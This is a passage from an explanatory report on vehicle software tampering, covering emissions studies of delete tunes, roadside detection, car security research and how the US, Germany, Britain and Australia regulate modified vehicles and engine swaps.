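EPA's fleet-wide comparison also gives a lower ratio. The agency equated the 557,478 altered trucks with 9.7 million additional compliant ones, or about 17 for each altered truck. Many of the altered trucks were older models with weaker controls, so removing those controls added less pollution. Each alteration adds more pollution as manufacturers build cleaner vehicles. Trucks with urea catalysts, the newest type, made up 37 percent of the altered trucks but produced 58 percent of the extra NOx.

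### How much of the pollution comes from the software

EPA reported that recalibrating an engine with a tuner can triple its NOx emissions even when the filters and catalysts are still in place. The result comes from tests of one company's products, so it does not show how many tunes have this effect.

Perhaps more often, software matters because it makes driving without emission controls practical. *An Estimate of the NOX Emissions of Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* (2024), a Croatian study, illustrates this by accident. A Volkswagen workshop disconnected different combinations of a diesel van's emission controls, and the researchers drove it around Zagreb with a portable analyser on board. With all the controls working, the van emitted 0.85 grams of NOx over about 84 kilometres. With exhaust gas recirculation and urea dosing both disconnected, it emitted 124 grams over a slightly longer trip,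 about 140 times as much per kilometre.

But nobody had altered the van's software, so it responded as its manufacturer intended. A warning light came on, and when the workshop disconnected the urea system, a message warned that the engine would not start again after another 1,000 kilometres. An owner who wants to keep driving such a van needs to suppress these responses, which a delete tune does. The ratio of 140 is less informative because it comes from a single van that was unusually clean to begin with, emitting about a fifth of what the standard European emissions model predicted.

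The effect also depends on what the owner disables. Giechaskiel and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Tampering on On-Road and Off-Road Diesel Vehicle Emissions*, tested two diesel cars, two trucks and a tractor. Disabling the urea catalyst raised NOx more than tenfold in every vehicle. Tampering with the NOx sensor raised NOx much less but released a significant amount of ammonia. In a passenger car, tampering multiplied the number of particles by 1,000 to 10,000.

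### What roadside and diagnostic readings can tell apart

A truck may have high emissions because someone altered its software or removed a part, or because a part broke. Roadside instruments measure only the exhaust, so these causes are hard to tell apart.

O'Hare, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world NOX emissions and health impacts from tampered and malfunctioning heavy-duty vehicles*, used 2,343 roadside readings of tractor trucks in Alberta, a Canadian province with no law against tampering and no emissions inspections. They compared the share of trucks that exceeded a high-emission threshold with the share in Colorado, which has both a tampering law and inspections. Alberta's share was 20 percentage points higher overall, and 38 points higher among trucks at least seven years old and from model year 2010 or later.

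These percentages include both tampering and malfunction. They may be too low because the method treats every high reading in Colorado as normal variation or an ordinary fault, even though EPA has found apparently altered trucks there.

For the European study *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing* (2025), Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues drove behind 4,969 trucks in six countries between 2016 and 2023, sampled their exhaust and stopped some of them. They divided the NOx by the carbon dioxide to correct for how much the surrounding air had diluted the plume. In 2023, 8 percent of trucks measured in Germany had suspicious or high emissions, compared with 41 percent in Czechia. In the 2022 Czech campaign, the share was 39 percent by day and 70 percent at night, when drivers were less likely to meet the police.

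Authorities inspected 141 of the suspicious or high-emitting trucks. They found tampering in 38 percent of the high emitters inspected in Czechia in 2022 and 27 percent of those inspected in Denmark in 2020. The true shares may be higher, because finding a hidden device can take hours and require a good knowledge of the truck's software. Inspectors in Belgium decided that most of the trucks merely had a cold catalyst. Schmidt and colleagues doubted this, because the trucks had driven far enough to warm up and a falsified temperature signal produces the same symptom. Some drivers also tamper because a part has failed, so a truck can have both a defect and altered controls. In a few Volvo trucks, the problem was instead a missing mandatory update to the manufacturer's own software.

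The amount of NOx a truck emits can suggest how it was altered. Some owners install an emulator, a device or program that imitates the signals of a working urea system. Exhaust gas recirculation can keep working with an emulator installed, and two trucks altered this way emitted 5,000 to 6,000 milligrams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. Reprogramming the engine's control unit can turn off both systems, and emissions then typically exceed 12,000 milligrams per kilowatt-hour. Many trucks in Slovakia emitted more than 10,000, which suggests reprogramming but doesn't prove it.

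The diagnostic port provides better evidence of altered code. *Developing Tools to Quickly Find Potentially High Emitting Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Fulper, Warila and colleagues, 2024) describes how EPA staff and contractors read data from the ports of about 75 vehicles at an auction in 2023 and also examined the hardware. They classified 16 of the heavier trucks as tampered, including nine that showed no outward sign and were identified only from the data. All six of the tampered lighter trucks had visible evidence, such as missing exhaust parts.

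Even this method does not fully separate software from hardware. Some people hollow out a filter or catalyst and weld the casing shut, so a truck with an empty casing can look intact. An inspector can learn through the port that someone has disabled the monitoring, but still has to open the exhaust to find out what remains.

The 2023 team chose trucks it already suspected, so its results can't show how common tampering is across the whole fleet. For *Efforts to Identify and Quantify the Prevalence and Emissions Impact* (Fulper, Kamal and colleagues, 2025), EPA tested all 67 medium and heavy vehicles at a Colorado auction in July 2024 and found three that may have been tampered with. Colorado forbids the sale of tampered vehicles, so they may have been less common at the auction than on the road. In New Jersey that spring, 10 of 51 heavy trucks may have been tampered with. Even if those 51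 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 32 percent.

There is much less information on cars. Vermeulen, Kontses and colleagues (2023), in *Tampering of environmental protection systems on vehicles*, estimated from roadside inspections that up to 10 percent of trucks in the European Union had altered emission controls, but they had no comparable figure for cars. The Croatian researchers surveyed 2,000 car owners, and 10.45 percent admitted to altering an emission control. Of these, 77 percent said the periodic inspection had missed it. The owners volunteered by answering an anonymous online form advertised on flyers at inspection stations, so they may not be typical. The 10.45 percent also covers all methods, from new software to blocked valves.

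Vermeulen and colleagues worked in DIAS, an EU research project on preventing tampering. Using modelling, DIAS estimated that tampering would cause 3.7 million tonnes of extra NOx emissions and 26,000 premature deaths in the EU between 2022 and 2050 if nothing were done about it. Those totals depend on how many vehicles people have altered, which is the least certain number in this field.

### Crashes

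Official crash research attributes few crashes to vehicle faults of any kind. For its National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, NHTSA sent investigators to 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. They assigned most of the crashes a "critical reason", the last failure in the events leading to the crash. They attributed it to the driver in about 94 percent of these cases and to the vehicle in about 2 percent. Tyres and brakes accounted for more than half of the vehicle failures. Steering, suspension, transmission and engine problems together accounted for about 3 percent of vehicle failures, which is fewer than one in a thousand of all these crashes.

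The survey is a weak guide to software because it is almost twenty years old and its investigators identified vehicle failures mainly by looking at the outside of the car. That inspection could reveal a worn tyre but not a wrong number in a throttle table, and investigators could easily have recorded the effect of the wrong number as a driver's error.

No official American crash database appears to record whether a vehicle's software had been altered. Federal rules list the data that a modern car's event data recorder must store, including speed, braking and throttle position in the seconds before impact, but the list does not include the version of the engine's firmware. To discover an altered tune, an investigator would have to suspect one and read the control unit before the car was scrapped. Some individual cases are known, including five crashes that involved openpilot, which a later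 section discusses.

The best-known dispute over software's role in a fatal crash concerned a manufacturer's own code. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard experts criticise Toyota's throttle software and held the company liable for a crash in which a car had accelerated unexpectedly. Two years earlier, NASA engineers working for NHTSA had examined Toyota's throttle system and found no electronic fault that explained reports of unexpected acceleration. Even specialists with access to the source code can disagree about one model, so a police officer has little chance of identifying a faulty tune at the roadside.

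The lack of data therefore does not show that altered software is safe. Such software is unlikely to cause a large share of all crashes, since insurers and courts would probably have noticed a pattern. But if modified cars are rare, they could be twice as likely to crash as ordinary ones without noticeably affecting national figures. Measuring that risk would require knowing how many altered cars are on the road and comparing them with similar cars and similar drivers. People who tune a car for speed may drive faster anyway, so a simple comparison could attribute the effects of their driving to the software.

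### What the security experiments proved

In 2010, security researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego tested what hostile code could do on a car's internal network. Through a laptop connected to the diagnostic port, they could stop the engine, lock individual brakes or prevent the brakes from working, whatever the driver did with the brake pedal. They ran some of these tests with the car moving on a closed airfield. The control units accepted the commands because messages on the internal network, known as CAN, carried no proof of their origin.

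In its 2015 filing on security research, EFF recounted that the team had reached safety-critical units through less protected parts of the car. The team was therefore worried about the many aftermarket devices that connect to those parts. The team also wrote a program that ran the windscreen washers and wipers once the car reached a certain speed, then restarted the control unit and erased itself. Altered code can therefore affect a car without leaving evidence for a crash investigator.

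The 2010 experiment required someone to plug in a device, but in July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over an unmodified Jeep Cherokee remotely, through the mobile connection of its entertainment system. To reach the CAN bus, they first had to replace the firmware of a chip in the entertainment unit. They then made the car lose power while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and disabled its brakes at low speed in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The attack showed that a dashboard computer, usually the least hazardous place for altered software, can become a route to the brakes if the networks are connected.

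Both demonstrations are now old, and they didn't show that such attacks were common, only that they were possible. Skilled people spent months on each, intending to misuse the car. An owner's fuel table contains none of the commands they used. Many manufacturers have since put gateways between the networks and added message authentication, but the problem remains. In 2025 the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could get into the systems of a 2020 Nissan Leaf through Bluetooth and turn the steering wheel remotely, even while the car was moving.

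The signatures that protect firmware can also become easier to forge as computers get faster. EFF wrote in 2015 that some vehicles relied on 1,024-bit keys, which experts expected to be breakable within about five years. A tuner who broke a manufacturer's signing key could use it to load a new calibration, and an attacker could use it to load malicious code. Cars with longer keys don't have this weakness.

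### Whether open code is safer

EFF, by contrast, argued that the law should let outsiders look for dangerous faults because the security research showed they could find them. Before the Jeep demonstration, Miller had told the Copyright Office that every system he had examined was vulnerable to some kind of serious attack. Researchers had also written a fix for one of the weaknesses they found. In EFF's view, faults last longest in code that independent experts cannot read, and a manufacturer has more reason to check its software if others will check it too.

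The Jeep recall supports this argument, since Fiat Chrysler announced it within days of the public demonstration. The Volkswagen case also supports it. Road tests had revealed the emissions, and Contag and colleagues then used the firmware to show how the cheating worked. Carmakers can reply that publishing a weakness helps attackers until every car has the fix, which may take years if owners have to visit a dealer. That risk justifies giving manufacturers time before publication, but it doesn't justify forbidding the research.

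The argument is stronger for reading code than for changing it. A researcher who studies a brake controller on a bench endangers nobody, but an owner who drives with her own version puts other people at risk as well as herself. If her code is open source, others can review it, but there is no guarantee that anybody will. A popular project may have hundreds of readers, while a fork for one unusual engine may have only its author. Reviewers can spot a program that ignores a brake signal, but they can't tell from a table of fuel values whether the exhaust will be clean. Outsiders have repeatedly found faults in manufacturers' closed code, but that doesn't show that open vehicle software has fewer.

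## How physical modifications are made street-legal

Owners changed engines, springs and exhausts long before cars contained software, so governments already have rules on which altered cars may use public roads. The rules rely on four tools: numerical limits that anyone can check with a measurement, advance approval of parts, official inspection of a single car, and certification by a private engineer. Most governments combine several of them. The tools differ mainly in who must prove that a change is acceptable and how much the proof costs.

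### Limits an owner can measure

US states regulate many changes to a vehicle's body, lights and exhaust with simple numerical limits. Suppose a Californian wants to raise the suspension of a pickup with a maximum loaded weight of 6,000 pounds. The state's Vehicle Code limits the frame height of trucks of that weight to 30 inches, compared with 23 inches for an ordinary car. The body floor may be at most five inches above the frame, and the headlamps must be 22 to 54 inches from the ground. She reads the truck's weight rating on the label in the door frame, fits the new suspension, parks on level ground and measures. If the measurements are within the limits, she needs no application, fee or certificate for the change in height.

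California limits both window tint and exhaust noise, but owners don't have to prove they comply unless a police officer cites them. The front side windows must let through at least 70 percent of visible light, and the exhaust of a car or truck under 6,000 pounds may not exceed 95 decibels in a standard test. A cited owner must correct the fault or contest the citation. An owner cited for noise can have the exhaust tested at an official station.

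The limits differ between states. Texas allows front side windows that let through only 25 percent of the light, so a Texan who moves to California may have to remove her window film. A more serious weakness is that these limits often measure danger only indirectly. Two trucks with the same frame height can behave differently in a sudden swerve, depending on their springs, tyres and load.

Manufacturers program stability control for a car's particular brakes, tyres, suspension and weight, according to the introduction to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *National Code of Practice for Light Vehicle Construction and Modification* (2021). Raising the suspension can therefore make the original program unsuitable, even if no one has changed the software.

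The Australian state of New South Wales limits how far owners may raise a recent car with stability control without having it tested. The Licensed Certifiers Association's *Did You Know* (2024) explains that they may raise the suspension by 50 millimetres and fit tyres up to 7 percent larger in diameter. On a tyre 712 millimetres across, 7 percent is about 50 millimetres. Half of that is below the axle, so the car rises by another 25 millimetres, for a total of 75. An owner who wants to go higher must have the stability control tested, and the association says the cost of the test often makes a higher lift uneconomic.

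### Part certificates in Germany

A German car needs an operating permit, which it normally has because an authority approved the model. Under section 19 of the vehicle licensing regulation (StVZO), the permit ends if the owner makes a change that turns the car into a different kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger road users, or worsens its exhaust or noise emissions. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2018), explained that when a change worsens exhaust emissions, the permit lapses without any official decision. The owner may then drive the car only for an assessment by an official expert.

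The same analysis argued that a rise in carbon dioxide should not count as a worsening of exhaust emissions in this sense. On that reading, a car loses its permit if a change makes it emit more soot, but not just because a change makes it burn more fuel.

Part certificates spare most owners this trouble. Someone who wants to lower her car first checks whether the springs have an approval that lists her model, because otherwise the approval does not protect her permit. Some approvals require only that she follow the instructions and carry a copy of the approval. Others require her to have an inspector promptly confirm that the springs match the certificate and are fitted correctly. She then carries the confirmation in the car, unless the registration document already records the change.

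A part's manufacturer pays for the approval tests and recovers the cost from everyone who buys the part. The owner pays only for the part and any inspection of the installation. Testing therefore adds little to the price of a popular part, but a small manufacturer may never sell enough parts for a rare car to recover the cost. A certificate for one part also doesn't necessarily cover its effect when combined with others, such as lower springs with wider wheels.

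Before 2024, many parts in Germany came with a *Teilegutachten*, a testing organisation's assessment of the part, and the buyer always needed an inspection after fitting it. The Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2024) abolished this route and introduced a national type approval for parts. It also let parts makers test altered vehicles on the road without losing the permit, provided that they already hold part approvals or have passed an authority's initial assessment. A volunteer project would usually meet neither condition.

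The amendment also extended section 19 to software changes. Anyone who changes the software of a vehicle already in use must follow the officially published rules for such changes and the current state of the art. This requirement does not cover software for add-ons that need no approval. German law thus expressly treats a software change as a vehicle modification, but section 19 itself contains no test that an owner could use to judge whether a new calibration is acceptable.

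### Inspection of the individual car

In Germany, an owner whose modification has invalidated the car's permit can ask an expert to assess the finished car. If the expert finds that the car still meets the regulations, the authority issues a new permit. The owner must provide any evidence the expert needs and can't share the cost with other buyers of the same part.

Britain's Individual Vehicle Approval (IVA) applies the same idea mainly to cars not yet registered there, such as imports and home-built cars. Someone who builds a kit car around a scrapped car's engine first gets a new identification number from the vehicle registration agency, the DVLA. They then apply to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which usually replies within 10 working days, according to *Apply for Individual Vehicle Approval (IVA)*.

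The builder must provide most of the evidence. DVSA's *IVA 1C Guidance Notes* (2026) require her to declare that she built the car for her own use and to provide evidence of the weights it can carry. She must also prove when the engine was made, because its age determines the emissions limits. The inspection takes 240 minutes on average and costs £450 during working hours, according to the government's *Vehicle approval test costs* (2022). If the car fails, a second inspection costs £90 and takes about 45 minutes. Once the car passes, she receives a certificate and can register the car.

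Most people who modify a car that is already on the road do not face this strict examination. DVSA gives a registered car the compulsory examination only if the owner has altered it so radically that it needs a new identification number. Other owners can choose a voluntary examination, which costs £580.64 for a home-built car.

In August 2025 the DVLA also relaxed its own rules. Cars that have had major structural changes or been converted to electric power can now keep their original identity if the keeper reports the work. Under the government's guidance *Structurally modified vehicles*, the keeper sends a form, the log book, photographs and, if the car needs one, proof of a current MOT, Britain's periodic roadworthiness test. *Structurally Modified Vehicles*, a guide from the classic-car association HCVA, gives cutting the chassis, removing a roof and altering the pillars as examples of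 structural changes.

The approval regulations also stop applying once a car is registered. A kit-car builder could pass the emissions test with one calibration and load another the next day. The ordinary roadworthiness rules would still cover her car, but she would not need a new approval.

### The engineer's certificate in Australia

Australia leaves much of the judgement about modifications to private engineers and qualified tradespeople, whom the states license or accredit. The national code for modified light vehicles, VSB 14, sets the technical rules for vehicles with a maximum loaded weight up to 4.5 tonnes.

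VSB 14 sorts changes by their likely effect on safety. Owners can add a radio, roof rack or tow bar without consulting anyone. If they follow the code, they can also make some more complicated changes without a certificate, such as fitting an engine that the manufacturer offered as an option for the same model, along with the brakes and other parts that came with it. Changes that could seriously affect the car's strength, handling or safety need a certificate from an accredited certifier, which the code calls a signatory.

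Each kind of certified change has its own modification code and a checklist. The engine section, in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *National Code of Practice for Light Vehicle Construction and Modification* (2011), has four:

- LA1 covers an engine from another source with up to 20 percent more power or mass than the largest the manufacturer offered.
- LA2 covers a replacement engine that exceeds 20 percent.
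- LA3 covers a turbocharger or supercharger that the manufacturer did not offer.
- LA4 covers modified engine components, including a different engine-management system.

Other codes cover brakes, bodywork, seats, fuel systems and suspension. For some changes, one code applies to the design and another to the finished work. An engineer can therefore certify the design of a brake conversion once, and several workshops can install it. Other signatories can then check the finished work.

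In New South Wales, an owner should speak to a licensed certifier before starting work, according to the NSW Government's *Modified and non-standard vehicles*. The certifier may want photographs or an inspection at each stage. When the work is finished, the certifier examines and tests the car and issues a compliance certificate, which the owner takes to a service centre to update the car's registration record. The certificate does not expire.

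The owner pays the certifier, so the certifier has a financial reason to keep customers happy. The Motor Report's *VSCCS Replaces Engineering Certification Scheme In NSW* described the state's earlier scheme as paper-based and open to manipulation, and quoted an official who said that up to 30 percent of examiners had too little insurance or none. If a badly certified car hurt someone, there might have been nobody able to pay compensation.

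The replacement scheme requires certifiers to hold $20 million of public liability insurance and $5 million of professional indemnity insurance, according to Service NSW's *Apply for a Vehicle Safety Compliance Certifier licence*. The state also audits certifiers by inspecting cars they have passed. Roads and Maritime Services' *Roads and Maritimes audit materials* (2024) requires auditors to repeat the original inspection and photograph significant differences with the measuring device in view. They must also look for innocent explanations, since the owner may have changed the car again after the certifier saw it.

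The state can cancel a certificate if it was issued fraudulently or negligently, or if later modifications have made it irrelevant. An owner who skips certification risks losing her insurance cover. Examiners at state inspection stations have a list of changes that need a certificate, so they can ask for one when they find an altered part.

Australia's national code, VSB 14, does not apply uniformly across the country. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Vehicle modification codes* replaces the national codes for high suspension lifts with the state's own. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Vehicle Standards Bulletin 14 (VSB 14)* page also still lists January 2011 versions of most sections, including those on engines and brakes.

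### One engine swap in California and New South Wales

The same engine swap can have different outcomes under two of these systems. Suppose a 2006 saloon weighs 1,200 kilograms and has no stability control. The largest engine its manufacturer offered was a 2.4-litre producing 120 kilowatts. The owner wants to install a 200-kilowatt 3.5-litre V6, without a turbocharger, from a 2010 saloon.

In California, an owner who swaps in a different type of engine needs an inspection by a referee, a state contractor who examines unusual vehicles for Smog Check, the state's emissions inspection programme. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Engine Changes* distinguishes this from replacing a worn engine with one of the same type, which needs no referee.

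The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Reference Guide* (2025) gives the detailed rules. The donor engine must be from the same model year as the car or newer, so the 2010 engine qualifies. It must also come from the same class of vehicle, so the same V6 from a sport utility vehicle that the manufacturer had certified as a light truck would fail. An engine certified only to federal standards cannot go into a car certified for California, though the reverse is allowed.

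Both cars have the standard on-board diagnostics, so the owner must transfer the donor's complete emissions system, including its intake, exhaust, fuel-vapour equipment and transmission. The catalyst nearest the engine may be up to 6 inches farther from it than in the donor car, but no closer. Other exhaust treatment devices may move by up to 12 inches, but each oxygen sensor must stay within an inch of its original position relative to them. These tolerances matter because a catalyst works only when it is hot, and it warms up more slowly farther from the engine.

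The referee then measures the exhaust, inspects the equipment and checks the diagnostic system. The system's self-tests must all be complete, the engine warning light must work, and nothing may be plugged into the diagnostic port. To check the software, the referee reads the calibration's identification and its verification number, a form of checksum, from the control unit. Both must match a certified configuration for the donor engine. If the car passes, the referee attaches a label under the bonnet, and the owner can use ordinary Smog Check stations from then on.

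In New South Wales, the first question is which modification code applies. The new engine has 200 ÷ 120 = 1.67 times the power of the largest original option, an increase of 67 percent, so the swap falls under LA2. The certifier next compares the engine's size with the car's original mass. VSB 14 gives these maximum capacities for passenger cars, in cubic centimetres:

| Original mass of the car | Without turbocharger or supercharger | With turbocharger or supercharger |
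|---|---|---|
| Under 800 kg | mass × 3 | mass × 2.5 |
| 800 to 1,100 kg | mass × 4 | mass × 2.75 |
| Over 1,100 kg | mass × 5 | mass × 3 |

The limit for this car is 1,200 × 5 = 6,000 cubic centimetres, so the 3,500-cubic-centimetre V6 is well within it. The code calls these limits "recommended", but a certifier who answers "no" to the checklist question about them cannot certify the car. The limits are also crude, since a car of 1,100 kilograms may have an engine of up to 4,400 cubic centimetres, while a car one kilogram heavier may have one of up to 5,505.

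The certifier also checks whether the rest of the car can handle the replacement engine. The engine's power and torque must not exceed what the transmission and axles can take, and the owner may have to fit better brakes and front suspension. If the load on the front or rear wheels rises more than 10 percent above that of the heaviest version of the model, someone must show that the axles, steering, brakes and tyres can carry it. LA2 does not cover an engine that needs substantial changes to the chassis or the wall behind the engine bay. Under the code, the owner is generally expected to use the donor vehicle's entire emission control system, from the air intake to the exhaust outlet.

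California's engine-change rules limit emissions but do not require a check that the brakes suit an engine with two-thirds more power. The Australian rules cover both emissions and the car's mechanical strength, but depend more on the certifier's judgement.

California also finds some illegal engine swaps late. An ordinary Smog Check station cannot approve a changed engine until the referee has approved it, but most petrol cars need no regular Smog Check until they are eight model years old. An owner who put a different engine into a 2024 car could avoid inspection until 2032, unless they sold the car in 2028 or later. In some rural areas, the state requires an inspection only when a car changes hands or is first registered in California.

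### The same swap with a different control unit

If the owner runs the V6 with an open-source engine controller, such as one based on rusEFI, the controller's calibration would not match the donor's certified configuration. In California, the car would fail inspection even if its exhaust were clean, unless the state's air regulator had approved the controller for that use. The owner would therefore need proof for the part, as in Germany.

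New South Wales lets owners use emissions tests to prove that a car with a replacement engine computer complies with the emissions rules. Roads and Maritime Services' *Changes to Light Vehicle Design Check Rules* (2013) lists replacing the original engine control unit among the changes that need certification. VSB 14 states that an aftermarket engine computer does not guarantee compliance with the emissions rules. The owner must show that the particular combination of computer and engine has passed an emissions test, or have the car tested. In 2013 the state offered free emissions tests at two of its inspection stations when a certifier requested them.

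Both Australian documents mention the physical computer, but neither specifically mentions a new calibration loaded into the factory one. Their broader rules could still cover it, because a change needs certification if it raises emissions above the applicable standard or increases power by more than 20 percent. The Mustang tune described earlier added about 20 horsepower, only a few percent of the car's output, so it would need a certificate only if it raised emissions above the standard, which the owner would have to measure the exhaust to determine.

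VSB 14 also forbids modifications that affect stability control unless someone adjusts the system to suit. The rule is sensible for a heavier engine or a taller suspension, but it means an owner may need to change software to make a mechanical modification legal, and the manufacturer may have locked the firmware that needs adjusting.

As with the British kit car, the owner could load a different calibration after passing the test. Her certificate could then be cancelled, but only if someone noticed that the numbers had changed.

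## The US ban on emissions tampering

US federal law protects a car's emission controls for as long as the car exists. Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act forbids tampering in part (A) and defeat devices in part (B). Both prohibitions still apply after the emissions warranty ends, according to *EPA Tampering Policy* (Bodine, 2020), a memorandum by EPA's then head of enforcement.

### Tampering and defeat devices

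Part (A) forbids any person to remove or "render inoperative" a "device or element of design" that the manufacturer installed to comply with emissions rules. After the first buyer takes delivery, a person violates this part only if they act knowingly. In a July 2026 letter to manufacturers, EPA (2026) confirmed that "any person" includes owners.

The ban covers software through the words "element of design." Bodine counts fuelling strategy and ignition timing among these elements, along with filters and catalysts. The values in a fuel table are therefore themselves an emission control, and an owner can tamper with a car by changing them, without touching its exhaust.

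Part (B) forbids anyone to make, sell, offer or install a part if "a principal effect" is to bypass, defeat or disable an emission control, and if the person knows or should know that buyers will use it that way. EPA treats tunes, and the devices that load them, as parts. Because the Act refers to "a" principal effect, not "the" principal effect, a seller can't avoid liability by showing that a tune also adds power. An owner who loads a delete tune herself may violate both Part (A) and Part (B), since she disables the control and installs the product.

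Part (B) covers making a defeat device as well as selling one, so a volunteer who writes a delete tune and gives it away could be liable too. General-purpose engine firmware such as rusEFI is a harder case because it can run an engine with or without its emission controls, depending on the calibration. The person who publishes a calibration that omits the controls therefore seems more likely to be liable than the programmers who wrote the firmware.

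Neither part mentions driving or reselling a vehicle that someone else altered, although EPA has written that using a defeat device might count as tampering. EPA (2020) noted in an enforcement alert that state laws in some cases forbid people to drive, sell or register a tampered vehicle.

The civil penalty is now up to $5,911 per vehicle or defeat device, according to National Law Review's *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance* (2026). In 2020 the limit was $4,819, and manufacturers and dealers faced up to $48,192 for each act of tampering. If inflation adjustments have raised that higher limit in the same proportion, it is now about $59,000.

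Because the penalty applies to each item, a company that sells 1,000 delete tunes risks up to $5.9 million, while the owner of one truck risks up to $5,911. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) reported that EPA made aftermarket defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and concluded 172 civil cases in that time, with penalties of $55.5 million. That is an average of about $323,000 per case. Individual owners are also liable, but EPA generally pursues companies that make or sell defeat devices, companies that alter commercial fleets, and workshops that routinely remove emission controls.

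Section 203(a)(5) of the Act also makes an exception for repairs. A mechanic may disable an emission control to repair or replace it, or as a necessary and temporary step in repairing something else, provided the control works properly afterwards.

### From the 1974 memorandum to the 2020 policy

Read literally, the tampering ban could make a workshop liable for fitting any exhaust part that the carmaker did not supply. EPA addressed this worry on June 25, 1974, in a document known as Memorandum 1A. According to EPA's own summary, a dealer who used an aftermarket part was not tampering if there was a "reasonable basis" to believe that it would not adversely affect emissions. The policy of November 23, 2020 replaced the memorandum but kept this test. It describes six grounds that EPA will typically accept:

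- **Restoration:** the work is a repair that returns the emission control to its certified configuration.
- **Replacement exhaust treatment on an older vehicle:** the vehicle is past its emissions warranty, the new system is of the same kind as the old one, and tests show that the vehicle would meet its standards for at least half of its regulatory useful life. The system must carry a permanent label.
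- **Added exhaust treatment:** someone adds a system to a vehicle that the manufacturer certified and built without one, and any person familiar with emission controls would expect it to reduce emissions.
- **Emissions testing:** tests of an identically altered vehicle show that it will meet all the applicable standards for its full useful life. A seller must market the product only for vehicles that the test vehicle properly represents.
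- **EPA certification:** EPA has certified the part, for example under its voluntary programme for aftermarket parts.
- **California exemption:** the California Air Resources Board (CARB) has approved the part or the change.

The grounds for replacement and added exhaust treatment concern hardware, so a tuner has to rely on restoration, testing or an official approval. The list is not exhaustive, but anyone relying on a ground must have the documents by the time of the sale or installation, so testing a product after EPA opens an investigation is normally too late if it has already been sold.

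EPA expects testers to use methods like those it requires of manufacturers certifying new vehicles. Where its regulations do not prescribe a test vehicle, the tester should choose the "worst case" among all the vehicles the product is intended for. The altered vehicle should also behave the same way during the test as outside it, which rules out a tune that keeps emissions low only during testing.

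The policy describes how EPA uses its discretion and does not change the law. The agency can depart from it or revoke it. EPA does not approve a reasonable basis in advance, so a tuner who relies on her own tests learns whether the agency accepts them only if it investigates. A buyer in Germany can check an approved part's certificate before fitting it, but an American buyer may have only the seller's test report.

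### The exception for diagnostics

The reasonable-basis policy does not cover changes to on-board diagnostics (OBD), the system that monitors a car's emission controls and reports faults. EPA may take enforcement action over such a change "regardless of effect on emissions".

This strictness is justified because an emissions test shows only how a car performs on the day of the test, while diagnostics can detect a catalyst that fails two years later. If a tuner has switched off the monitoring, that failure may go unnoticed, even if the car ran clean when it left the workshop.

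But the exception covers more than hidden filters. A tuner who raises the pressure in a turbocharged engine may also have to raise the limit at which the car reports excessive pressure. She could show that the exhaust still meets every standard and still face enforcement because she changed that diagnostic limit. Official approval is therefore more useful for a tune than a private test. California grants approval only if the manufacturer shows that the part will not impair the diagnostics, according to *Freedom to Fix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

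### Three tunes under the policy

Suppose the buyer of a used diesel pickup discovers that the previous owner removed the particulate filter and loaded a delete tune. She pays a workshop to fit a new filter and reload the manufacturer's calibration. EPA will generally take no action against the workshop for this restoration, because the agency compares the finished work with the certified configuration. Reloading the calibration also alters the diagnostics, but the Act's repair exception covers that change because it makes the diagnostics function properly again. The workshop could also refuse the job, but it could not update the delete tune and argue that the truck was no dirtier than before.

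A tune that adds power needs more evidence. Suppose the maker of a tune like the Mustang one described earlier tests a car before selling the first copy. The results show that the car will meet its standards for its full useful life, and the tune does not alter the diagnostics. The maker would have a reasonable basis, as would a buyer who has the documents before installing the tune. The policy's general test is that a change must not adversely affect emissions, but a reasonable basis that rests on testing depends on whether the car still meets its standards. The tune could therefore qualify even if it somewhat raised the emissions of a car that was well within its limits.

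This evidence covers only the calibration that the maker tested. If the buyer adjusts one fuel value to suit her car, it is no longer altered identically to the test vehicle. An EPA certificate generally does not cover a part that someone has altered or customised either. Open-source tuning depends on such adjustments. A project could pay to test one release, but each owner who changed the values, and each fork that distributed different ones, would need new evidence.

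A tune that switches off a particulate filter has no plausible defence under the policy, because it disables an emission control and the truck would fail the tests that the policy requires. It usually also suppresses the diagnostics, so it falls under the exception too. The maker and seller violate part (B), and whoever knowingly installs it violates both parts. Neither the filter's age nor the cost of replacing it matters.

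### Road cars converted for racing

The Act's definition of a motor vehicle excludes cars built and used exclusively for competition, so their owners can use any software they like. The dispute is over road-certified cars that owners later convert for the track. Racers and parts makers argue that such a car stops being a motor vehicle. In 2015, EPA proposed a rule under which these cars would remain motor vehicles, but it withdrew the wording in April 2016 after protests from the parts industry.

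The 2020 policy does not address converted cars or parts "purportedly" made for them, as EPA (2018) had announced when it previewed a draft. EPA has regulations for converting off-road vehicles and engines, such as dirt bikes, to competition-only use, but owners of road cars have no equivalent procedure.

The racers have a reasonable case when a car never returns to the road, because it covers few miles and nobody breathes its exhaust on a city street. But the same file also works in a pickup that someone drives to work, so a seller can label a delete tune "for racing only" and let the buyer decide where to use it. EPA's estimate of more than half a million altered diesel pickups is hard to explain by racing. Requiring owners to give up a converted car's road registration would separate racers from commuters better than a label does.

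Supporters of racing want Congress to settle the dispute by passing the Recognizing the Protection of Motorsports Act, or RPM Act. According to Speedway Media's *How the RPM Act Introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives Affects...*, the bill is meant to limit EPA's power to enforce the Clean Air Act in motorsport. Neither the tampering ban nor its repair exception, as EPA quoted them in January 2026, contained an exemption for racing. Any version of the bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

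### The end of criminal cases

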